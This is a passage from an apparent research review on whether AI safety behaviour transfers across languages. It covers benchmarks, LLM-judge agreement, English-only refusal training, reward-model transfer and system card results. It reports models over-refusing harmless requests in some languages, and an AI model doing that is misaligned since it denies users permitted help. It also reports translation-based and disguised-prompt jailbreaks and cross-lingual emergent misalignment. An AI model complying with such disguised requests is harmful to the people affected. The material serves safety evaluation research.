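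Each country in the benchmark has its own prompts and only one language, so the effect of language can't be isolated. The frontier models' average harmful compliance was 57.0% for the Emirates and 34.5% for the United States, but the difference could come from Arabic, from the local topics or from more effective disguises. The role of general language ability is also unclear. Across the frontier models and languages, higher scores on the knowledge test went with lower harmful compliance (a correlation of −0.47), but this relationship vanished once the team removed average differences between models and between languages. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence about how to count replies, but much weaker evidence about whether English safety training transfers.

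### Checking the judge

These studies produce too many replies for people to read, so a language model usually does the scoring, and it may itself be worse in some languages. Researchers compare its labels with those of native speakers, often using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of replies on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For 700 replies from seven countries, Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agreed with native speakers 82.9% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.66. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the replies.

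The native speakers marked replies only as safe or unsafe, and an irrelevant reply counted as safe. Their labels therefore support the harmful compliance rate but do not test whether the judge can tell a refusal from an irrelevant reply. The finding about local models depends on the judge being able to do so. The team also ran 1,000 simulations with labels randomly flipped at realistic error rates, and the correlation stayed near −0.81. This rules out random error as the explanation for the correlation, but not a consistent bias.

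A bias that differs between languages is the bigger danger for a language test. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 20% of harmful requests in both English and Bengali. If the judge misses 10% of those replies in English and 40% in Bengali, the measured rates will be 18% and 12%, and the model will seem safer in Bengali no matter how many prompts are tested.

The evidence on how well LLM judges do outside English is mixed. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) compared five models' judgments across 25 languages and found poor consistency, with an average kappa of about 0.3 and worse results in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports similarly low agreement between people and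 models in Indian languages, with an average kappa of 0.49 for choosing the better of two answers and 0.31 for scoring a single answer. But *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found agreement of 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the judge only had to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. In *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labeled 3,000 replies as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, and the judge's kappa was 0.64. Many disagreements were over borderline cases.

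The type of judgment probably explains much of this variation. Deciding whether a reply is dangerous is easier than rating its quality. But a safe-or-unsafe label cannot separate refusal from confusion, and judges seem less reliable when they have to make that distinction. In the study by Akinode and colleagues, GPT-4.1 chose the same one of three labels as the native speakers for 79.8% of Swahili replies but only 57.0% of Amharic ones. Its overall agreement was 65.1%, and two newer judges did only slightly better, with 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% for Opus 5. Judges did worst in Amharic, the language in which the models gave the largest number of irrelevant replies. Researchers therefore most need native speakers to check replies in the languages where those speakers are hardest to find.

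### Adding harmless requests

Harmful prompts alone cannot reveal over-refusal, and Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measured it. On one of those five, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was also more likely to reject harmless requests in those languages.

Harmless requests also show whether a model has lost its ability to tell which requests are harmful or has become more willing to act on any request. Nawal and colleagues found that four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. Fetching increased almost only for harmful requests, so a general increase in willingness to act does not explain the change.

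Measuring over-refusal requires the same three-way sorting of replies as measuring refusal of harmful requests. Akinode and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41% of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts in English and only 15% in Yoruba. The lower refusal rate did not mean more useful answers, which fell from 47% to 39% while irrelevant replies rose from 12% to 46%. Irrelevant replies to harmless requests are a better sign of incomprehension than irrelevant replies to harmful ones, because a harmless request gives the model no reason to be evasive.

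### Comparing aligned and unaligned models

A model might give worse answers in Korean because safety training made it too cautious, or because its Korean was always weaker. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to separate these causes by comparing four aligned models with versions of the same models that no longer had most of their refusal behavior. If both versions share the same weakness in Korean, the comparison cancels it out. For each language L they calculated

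safety gain = unsafe reply rate of the unaligned model − unsafe reply rate of the aligned model

safety cost = probability that a judge finds the unaligned model's answer more helpful

The researchers measured how much responses improved on harmful prompts and how much they worsened on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). The prompts were in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

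Yoon and colleagues conclude that the cost of safety is consistently higher for people who use other languages than for English speakers. Their figures support this for only two of the four models. The average cost outside English was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma-3 and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5. For Llama-3.3 the difference was only 0.6 points, and for Qwen3 the cost was 10.3 points lower outside English. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safeguards that don't activate in other languages, but Qwen3's safety gain in those languages was at most seven points lower than in English.

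A cost of 50% would mean that the judge had no overall preference. Gemma-3's cost was about 18% in English and 38% in Korean, so the judge usually preferred the aligned model in both languages, but by a smaller margin in Korean. The team describes many languages as suffering a "double penalty" of less safety gain and higher cost, and Gemma-3 in Korean is an example. Its safety gain was only about two points lower than in English, so nearly all of the difference was in usefulness.

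The disparities in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 held up fairly well to further checks. They fell to 13.3 and 8.0 points when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. Judging the answers in English translation instead of the original language made little difference. On ordinary requests that did not sound dangerous, the disparities fell to 6.2 and −0.1 points, which suggests that they come mostly from caution about safety.

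The team also checked the method by training two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, mixed with 20,000 English safety examples for one version and 20,000 ordinary multilingual instructions for the other. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. The larger Qwen3 model's result went in the same direction, which supports the method, but Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 had a higher safety cost outside English. Safety training in English may have changed the smaller model's behavior most in English, in both good and bad ways.

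### Checking comprehension directly

None of these measures shows whether a model understood a particular request. Nawal and colleagues tested this by asking the models, in a separate conversation, to summarize in English the goal of each harmful request and classify its intent as harmful or not. Four small models recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

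The team then compared these results with the answers the models gave after fetching a page. For requests the small models understood, the share of harmful answers was 71.0% in the four low-resource languages, about the same as the 67.9% in English. For requests they did not understand, the share fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the low-resource languages. The small models had seemed safer in these languages overall, but that apparent improvement came entirely from requests they had not understood.

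Another approach is to judge comprehension from the reply itself. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers scored each reply separately for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Some models that often refused in English never refused in Yoruba, but poor comprehension kept their harmful compliance down. Aya 101, which was trained on 101 languages, showed comprehension in only 28% of its Yoruba replies. A brief refusal, however, may give a reader little evidence of what the model understood. Asking the model a separate question gives clearer evidence, but it might understand a request when asked to summarize it and still misread it when answering.

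*AfriGuard* (2026) likewise warns that a model's weak language ability can lead researchers to overestimate how well it refuses. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) found the same problem in models that process sound and images, and recommends scoring safety only on requests that the model is first shown to understand.

Checking whether a model understood the prompts can change the results. In a hypothetical example, a researcher gives a model 100 harmful prompts in English and the same 100 in language X, then tests whether it understood each prompt in X.

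| | Refused | Answered harmfully | Irrelevant reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Language X, all prompts | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Language X, passed the check | 58 | 12 | 0 | 70 |
| Language X, failed the check | 2 | 13 | 15 | 30 |

Harmful compliance is 5% in English and 25% in X, a gap of 20 points. Among the prompts that passed the check, compliance in X is 12 out of 70, or about 17%, so the gap falls to about 12 points. The refusal gap shrinks more, from 35 points to about 12.

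The researcher should also look at the English results for the same 70 prompts, because the prompts that passed may be shorter or blunter than the rest. If all five harmful English answers were to prompts in this group, the English rate would be 7% and the gap 10 points. If none were, the gap would be 17 points. The sample is also small. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from roughly 2 to 22 points.

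The model gave harmful answers to 13 of the 30 prompts that failed the check, so it almost certainly understood something in them. It may have recognized the topic but missed the intent, or it may have understood the prompt but been unable to summarize it in English. Failing the check therefore doesn't prove incomprehension, and excluding the prompts that failed could make the gap look smaller than it is.

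If the check is reliable, the remaining gap shows that misunderstanding the basic request does not explain all of the extra harmful answers. It does not show that the model has weaker values in X. The model might understand the basic request but miss a nuance that makes it harmful, or it might recognize the harm but fail to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which uses matched harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages, states the second explanation in its title. If the model's refusals depended only on English wording, its 83% refusal rate on the prompts that passed would be hard to explain. The unadjusted figure matters more to people who speak X, though, because the model gave harmful answers to 25 of the 100 prompts, whether or not it understood them.

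## Training in one language and testing in others

Researchers can't tell from released models whether English alignment training carries over to German, because developers seldom disclose how much German the training data contained. Several research teams have avoided this problem by training models themselves on data in languages they choose, then measuring how the models' behavior changes in other languages.

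The two main experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO). For each prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the same model gave it before training, and β controls how far the two can drift apart. If every pair is in English, the loss depends only on English answers. Any change in Korean is a side effect, and these experiments measure that side effect.

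### English training and toxic text in 17 languages

The early positive result concerns toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenity, rather than refusal. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic continuation and a preferred harmless one. They tested the models in 17 languages on about 1,000 prompts that invite toxic continuations. Some prompts were professionally translated from English, and others targeted toxicity specific to one culture. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and an automatic classifier scored them.

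The main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the average across the 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The other models improved too, but the larger ones improved less.

| Model | Parameters | Before training | After English training | Parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% | All |
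| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | All |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | Under 2% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | Under 2% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | Under 2% |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | Under 2% |

The training method, shown in the last column, probably explains much of the difference. To save computing power, Li and colleagues trained the larger models through adapters, small sets of added parameters that leave the original ones unchanged. When they trained the smaller BLOOM model both with adapters and in full, the adapter version remained more toxic. They did not fully train any of the larger models, so size could still play a part.

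The training made the continuations less predictable to a separate language model, which usually indicates less fluent text. That model's perplexity on mGPT's continuations rose from 18.7 to 23.7. Part of the rise may be harmless, because about 40% of the prompts contain toxic words and a polite continuation of an obscene sentence is unlikely. The larger BLOOM model did about as well as before the training on knowledge and reasoning tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

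### Neurons that respond to toxicity in many languages

Li and colleagues looked for the cause of the transfer in mGPT's feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal state separately. Such a layer takes a state x and adds to it

Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ = f(kⱼ · x)

and each j is one neuron. The vector kⱼ determines which inputs activate the neuron, vⱼ determines what the neuron adds, and f is a fixed function. Researchers can project vⱼ onto the model's vocabulary to see which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

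The team trained a classifier on English comments to find the direction in mGPT's internal states that separates toxic from harmless text. They took the 100 vectors vⱼ closest to that direction and kept the 36 whose neurons were active when mGPT continued the English test prompts. Although the search used only English, several of these neurons each promoted words for a single idea in many languages. One made words for sex more likely in several languages, including English, Spanish and Russian.

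Before preference tuning, the team manually lowered the activity of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the feed-forward layers, and the model's average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. When they raised the activity of just four of the neurons, the model continued harmless openings in Chinese, French and Spanish with sexual text. After the English preference tuning, the average activity of the 36 neurons was lower in every language.

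This is good evidence that the same neurons contribute to toxic text in all 17 languages, but weaker evidence that the training worked mainly through them. The team didn't reactivate the neurons in the trained model to see whether the toxicity came back, couldn't name a toxic theme for at least 12 of the 36 neurons, and ran this analysis on only one model.

A pattern tied to English wording (explanation A) would not have reduced toxicity in Korean or Arabic, so the result favors explanation B or C. It fits B well because a model can pass this test by avoiding obscene and insulting words in every language, without considering whether anyone would be hurt.

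### Which languages benefited most

The reduction was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech and largest in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish. Li and colleagues suspected that English training helps a language more when the model represents that language similarly to English. They measured this similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. For example, they took mGPT's internal representation of a Korean sentence, found the most similar representation among the English sentences, and checked whether it belonged to the translation. They used 200 matched prompts and averaged the accuracy over all layers.

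Retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in the toxicity of the worst continuation, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. In three other models the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. This fits the idea of a shared concept space, but the languages with poor retrieval also differ from English in other ways. The four languages that benefited least had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, and three of them don't use the Latin alphabet. With only 17 languages, the correlation cannot separate these influences. The toxicity classifier covered no low-resource languages, where transfer would probably be weakest.

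### Refusal training in 12 European languages

Refusing a harmful request seems to require more than avoiding toxic words, since the model has to recognize what the user wants and decline. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran the most detailed experiment on whether refusal transfers across languages. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers twelve languages, of which they class six as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). Even the low-resource six all have far more text available than a language like Yoruba.

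Language models wrote harmful questions separately in each language, following the same 14 categories of harm. Each question comes with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The team used DPO to train two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Other developers had already removed most of the models' refusal behavior. The team compared four training mixes and tested every model on 1,400 harmful questions per language. The table gives harmful compliance rates.

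| Training data | Pairs | 8B: high-resource | 8B: low-resource | 8B: all 12 | 70B: high-resource | 70B: low-resource | 70B: all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusal removed | 0 | 59.77% | 58.99% | 59.38% | 67.17% | 68.69% | 67.93% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76% | 3.29% | 2.52% | 1.17% | 9.06% | 5.12% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56% | 3.85% | 3.20% | 0.59% | 5.18% | 2.89% |
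| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36% | 2.89% | 2.13% | 1.17% | 2.86% | 2.01% |
| All 12 (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06% | 5.98% | 3.52% | 0.17% | 0.77% | 0.47% |

English training alone reduced harmful compliance by more than 90% in both models, but Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that aligning a model only in English is "insufficient to ensure cross-lingual safety". Their results for the larger model support this. After English-only training, it answered 19.80% of the harmful questions in Slovenian and 13.54% in Slovak, compared with 1.47% and 0.71% after balanced training.

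The smaller model, with 8B parameters, had a lower average rate of harmful compliance after English-only training (2.52%) than after balanced training (3.52%). In Slovak, the rate was 3.63% with English data alone and 9.23% with a mix that included Slovak. The paper's text describes the balanced mix as the safest at both sizes, but the results in its table contradict this for the 8B model. On the toxic prompts that Li and colleagues had used, this model also gave fewer harmful replies after English-only training (0.99%) than after balanced training (2.23%).

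### Separating language from the amount of data

The balanced mix contained twelve times as many pairs as the English one. Because the team made three passes through each mix, the balanced model also received about twelve times as many updates. Its advantage at 70B could therefore come from the additional languages, the additional training, or both. Training on 34,668 English pairs, or on 2,889 pairs spread over the 12 languages, would help separate these effects, but the team did neither.

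The 70B model trained on the six high-resource languages had half as much data as the one trained on the balanced mix. Its harmful compliance was 0.42 points higher in those six languages and 4.41 points higher in the six it had not trained on. Having less data would not obviously produce such an uneven difference by itself, so including a language in the training probably helps. But the rates in the trained languages were already so low that they had little room to fall.

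The comparison is fairer for the 8B model, because Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained it on each language separately with the same number of pairs. Averaged over all 12 test languages, harmful compliance was 2.5% after training in English, 3.5% after French, 5.8% after German and 20.8% after Latvian. In seven of the eleven other languages, harmful compliance was lower after English training than after training in the test language. In Latvian, for example, the model answered 6.16% of the harmful questions after English training and 8.07% after Latvian training.

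Data quality may explain some of this. When a reviewer checked 100 pairs per language, every preferred answer was a refusal, but the share of rejected answers that were dangerous varied from 57% in German to 96% in Polish. A model should learn more about what to avoid from rejected answers that are dangerous. But quality can't be the whole explanation, because French did well with only 63%.

The team also reports that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. The model trained in Spanish had a harmful compliance rate of 1.93% in Portuguese, and the one trained in Portuguese had a rate of 2.07% in Spanish. Lithuanian and Latvian, the two Baltic languages in the set, don't follow this pattern. The model trained in Latvian had a rate of 18.04% in Lithuanian, higher than its rates in German and French. How well the model knows the training language may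 matter more than how closely that language is related to the test language.

### Refusals in the wrong language

After English-only training, the 70B model almost always answered in the language of the question, but the 8B model did so less than half the time in the low-resource languages and only 23.4% of the time in Slovak. It presumably answered mostly in English instead.

The language of the replies may help explain why balanced training did worse at 8B. In the low-resource languages, English-only training produced fewer replies in the user's language than balanced training (about 47% against 70%) and fewer harmful replies. In the high-resource languages, it produced more of both (87% against 67% for replies in the user's language). A small model may refuse more readily in English than in Slovak, but this is a guess, because Krasnodębska and colleagues don't break down harmful replies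 by language.

An English refusal to a Slovak question is still evidence of transfer, because training on English-only data changed the model's response to a harmful question in another language. But it is weaker evidence of depth than a Slovak refusal, because English training directly rewards openings such as "I cannot", which a model can reuse when it answers Slovak questions in English. The 70B model's German results are better evidence of depth, because the model replied in German and English-only training reduced its harmful compliance from 49.80% to 1.40%.

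Some of the 8B model's safe replies may also have been poor. The team did not separate irrelevant replies from refusals or test for over-refusal. They gave the models 50 ordinary writing tasks per language, and a language model graded the results for correctness from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model averaged 2.05 before the refusal training, 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training. Its scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, which suggests that it still understood these languages but had become worse at doing tasks in them. The correctness grades need some caution because the published fluency and correctness scores for the mix without English are identical in each of the six high-resource languages.

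### A model with earlier safety training

Both Llama models had gone through Meta's safety training before other developers removed their refusal behavior. That removal may have left much of the earlier training intact. If so, a small amount of English data could have reactivated an existing multilingual behavior instead of teaching a new one that transferred from English to other languages.

The 8B results suggest that the English data did more than this. Meta's original 8B model answered 33.65% of the harmful Slovenian questions, while the version retrained in English answered only 2.09%. At 70B, English-only training did not bring the Slovenian rate back down to the original 7.43%. Neither comparison shows what the same English data would teach a model with no previous safety training. The toxicity experiment is a cleaner test of this, at least for mGPT and BLOOM, which were pretrained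 models.

The questions also differ between languages because language models wrote each set separately. The Slovenian set may be harder to refuse than the English one, so comparisons between mixes in the same language are more reliable than comparisons between languages. The two classifiers that filtered the training data also scored the test replies, and a third model decided when they disagreed. Any consistent errors the classifiers make in Slovenian would affect both the training data and the test scores.

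English-only training was therefore clearly worse than a much larger multilingual set for the 70B model, mainly in the low-resource languages, and no worse overall for the 8B model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a later paper on multilingual safety training, cites the RefusEU result as showing that English-only refusal training "transfers unevenly". That description is more cautious than the RefusEU paper's "insufficient" and fits the figures better.

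### Reward models applied across languages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback could also carry English preferences into other languages through the reward model. A developer might train a reward model on English ratings and then use it to score a language model's Spanish answers. The language model would still train in Spanish, so only the reward model's judgment of quality would have to transfer.

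Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested this on summarization in six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) and on open-ended conversation in three. They used a reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. In best-of-n selection, they left the language model unchanged, had it write several answers, and kept the one with the highest score. Judges then compared the results with the same model's answers before either method was applied, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

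Reward models trained in another language generally helped. Human judges preferred the resulting answers in more than 70% of cases for the best language pairs. In summarization, best-of-n selection had an average win rate of 58.8% across all 30 pairs of different languages, as judged by a large language model. Translating the ratings and training a new reward model in the target language did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

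A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model learns to give higher scores to particular words, which a language model writing in the same language can exploit. A model that writes in Turkish rarely produces the English words that an English reward model scores highly. Their evidence for this is slight, since a simple count of the words in a summary explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63% in other languages.

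Unlike the toxicity experiment, this one found no simple way to predict which languages would transfer well. Neither grammatical similarity nor the amount of pretraining text explained the results. For instance, Vietnamese was the best source language for English summaries under reinforcement learning. English was most often the best source overall, possibly because its data was better annotated.

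The results show that a preference for better answers can transfer across languages, but part of that preference may be superficial. In the conversation task, some reward models predicted human choices less accurately than a rule based only on which answer was longer. The reward models agreed with the length rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% expected from their accuracies alone. A reward model can apply a length preference in any language without understanding quality.

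### A surface habit that crosses languages

An experiment on capital letters gives a clearer example of a superficial trait that transfers. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to stop models from learning unwanted traits that appear in their training data alongside useful ones. During training, the examples include an added instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. The instruction is left out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere.

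In one test, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short math problems in English whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. The team repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without the instruction, this second model answered new questions in English, but often in capitals. Its fine-tuning answers had all been in Spanish, so the capitals had carried over from Spanish to English.

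In a replication with Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with the Spanish instruction answered in capitalized English 35% of the time under a standard system prompt (a general instruction that precedes the conversation) and 75% of the time when the prompt also requested concise answers. The model trained without the Spanish instruction did so 1% and 2% of the time, because it had learned to answer in Spanish. The original model never answered in capitals.

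This differs from language shift because the questions were in English throughout and only the language of the answers changed. The experiment therefore shows that a habit can carry over from answers in one language to answers in another, but not that it appears when users write in a new language.

The figures are also weak evidence of how strongly such habits transfer in general, because the added instruction can interfere with them. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers written in capitals and used the same method to suppress the malice. Capitalization fell from 99.4% to 54.8% when each example's instruction came from a set of three, and a single fixed instruction largely blocked it. The method's effect also depended partly on whether the system prompt matched the one used in training. The Spanish instruction also weakened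 the learning of capitals in the original experiment with GPT-4.1.

Even so, the result is only partial evidence against explanation A. Transfer to German rules out a habit tied to particular English words, but not a crude habit that has a counterpart in German. For example, a model could learn to begin with an apology whenever a request sounds aggressive, whatever language it is writing in. Researchers could check for this by adding a harmless habit to the same English training data, such as ending each refusal with a proverb, and measuring how far it spreads to other languages. If the proverbs appeared in German as reliably as the refusals, the transfer of refusal would be poor evidence that the model understands harm.

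### Bad behavior and lost refusals

Undesirable behavior can cross languages too. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples sometimes makes it misbehave much more broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful data in English, then tested for broad misbehavior in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misbehavior appeared in all eight languages and was strongest in those whose internal representations overlapped most with a direction that the researchers associate with misalignment.

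That pattern resembles the one for toxicity, where languages closer to English improved more. The same shared representations may therefore spread the effects of both good and bad training across languages. If so, transfer depends more on how a model represents languages than on whether the behavior is desirable.

Refusals can also disappear in one language and survive in another. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) began with six small models that already refused many harmful requests. They fine-tuned each model separately in nine languages on the same 1,000 harmless examples, and repeated every run three times. Including variations in settings, they tested 357 models on 440 harmful prompts in English and in the fine-tuning language. Native speakers reviewed the translated prompts. Unlike the RefusEU mixes, this design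 keeps the amount and content of the training data equal across languages.

The effects varied by model and by language. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed how often it complied with harmful English prompts. Fine-tuning it in other languages generally made it comply less in English but much more in the training language. After training on harmless Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B in any of the languages made it comply more in English, but its compliance in the training language rose for only about half of them.

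These results are hard to explain if refusal depends only on a single rule shared by all languages, because weakening that rule should affect every language in the same direction. At least part of the behavior must depend on the language, but that part could be how well the model answers rather than how it judges harm. The models usually complied less often outside English before fine-tuning, and Hawkins and colleagues note that fine-tuning may have made them better at answering in other languages. A model that had seemed safe in Portuguese because its answers were poor could then become more harmful without any change in how it judges requests.

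## Comparing released models across languages

Large gaps between languages first appeared in released models. According to *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in 2023 that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages could get around GPT-4's safeguards, and Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that harmful answers were more likely in such languages. Developers have since replaced those models several times, and the size of the gap now depends heavily on the model and the language.

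### Frontier models in seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports the company's own tests on single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The requests cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. The main measure is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests for which the model's reply did not help with the harm. It was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the one used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Over-refusal was 0% without the prompt and 0.34% with it. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

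All these figures pool the seven languages, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. A pooled figure still limits how badly the model can have done in any one language. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts, and the model failed on a share f of all prompts, then

failure rate in any one language ≤ 7f

because a higher rate would by itself produce more failures than the total. With the claude.ai system prompt, f is 0.47%, so the rate in the worst language could be at most about 3.3%. Without it, f is 5.33% and the limit is 37%, which leaves room for a very large gap. On child safety the limit is 0.7% even without the system prompt, since the pooled harmless response rate was 99.90%. These limits are approximate, because Anthropic does not state how it divided the prompts among the languages.

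Anthropic's earlier *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) breaks down results for the same seven languages. On harmful requests, the languages scored about the same, and English had the lowest harmless response rate. But over-refusal was higher in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in English, French, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic suggests that the model is slightly more cautious about sensitive but harmless topics in some languages. Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-3, where safety training reduced helpfulness more for Korean users than for English users.

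The similar scores on harmful requests are weak evidence that the models are equally safe across languages, because nearly all the scores were close to 100%, and Anthropic calls the tests saturated. To make them harder, it generated 140,000 new prompts, making the intent of the harmful ones less explicit and adding elaborate justifications to the harmless ones. Opus 4.6 still gave harmless replies to 99.18% of the harmful prompts and refused only 0.04% of the harmless ones. But Anthropic ran the harder tests only in English, which it cites as a likely reason over-refusal was lower than on the ordinary test. Neither test would have revealed a gap in Hindi or Arabic that appears only when a request is disguised. Such gaps are possible, since the disguised prompts in XL-SafetyBench drew harmful answers from frontier models for every country tested.

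Claude Mythos Preview came between these two models. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card's appendix, describes "minimal differences" for it across the same seven languages. The summary gives a harmless response rate of 97.84% and an over-refusal rate of 0.06%, but no figures for individual languages. The topic of a request mattered much more than its language. According to the summary, the model failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal and controlled substances, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6.

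Illegal substances also account for most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and the slightly safer Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, often while discouraging drug use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that Opus 5.5 also had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, mainly on the same topic. If the mix of topics differed between languages, this weakness could easily look like a language gap.

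OpenAI reports results for GPT-5.5, which it has since replaced, by category of harm. It also estimates how often the model produces disallowed content in conversations that resemble real traffic. This measures overall harm well, but each language appears in proportion to its use, so a failure confined to Yoruba would barely change the result. Requests to translate text containing disallowed content don't break OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI found that they had distorted one of its scores. The same problem could affect any multilingual test, since people often show a model offensive text to have it translated.

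### How well Claude models know each language

The seven languages in Anthropic's safety tests all have a great deal of text available for training, though Hindi perhaps has the least. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of its developer documentation, covers a wider range of languages. It gives scores on Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of a widely used exam-style knowledge test. The newest model listed there is Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table shows eight of the languages. Each figure is the percentage by which a model scored below its own English result.

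| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Chinese | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Korean | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Arabic | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Hindi | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Bengali | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Swahili | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Yoruba | 1.5% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 13.0% |

The figures are relative, so they don't show how many questions a model got right. If Haiku 5.5 answered 85% of the English questions correctly, its Yoruba score would be 13% lower, at about 74%, and its share of wrong answers would rise from 15% to 26%. With the same English score, Fable 5.2 would score nearly 84% in Yoruba.

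Scores fall much more from French to Yoruba in the smaller models. Fable 5.2 loses about one point, while Haiku 5.5 loses almost eleven. A safety test in Yoruba would therefore measure Fable 5.2's refusals with little interference from poor comprehension. But the seven languages in the safety tests do not include Yoruba or Swahili. Russian is one of the seven, but it is missing from the capability table.

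High scores on this test also don't guarantee good conversation. The models ran at maximum reasoning effort, and choosing among given answers is easier than writing a useful reply. Claude Haiku 4.5, a predecessor of Haiku 5.5, often gave irrelevant replies to harmless Yoruba requests in the study by Akinode and colleagues.

### Four small models in Somali

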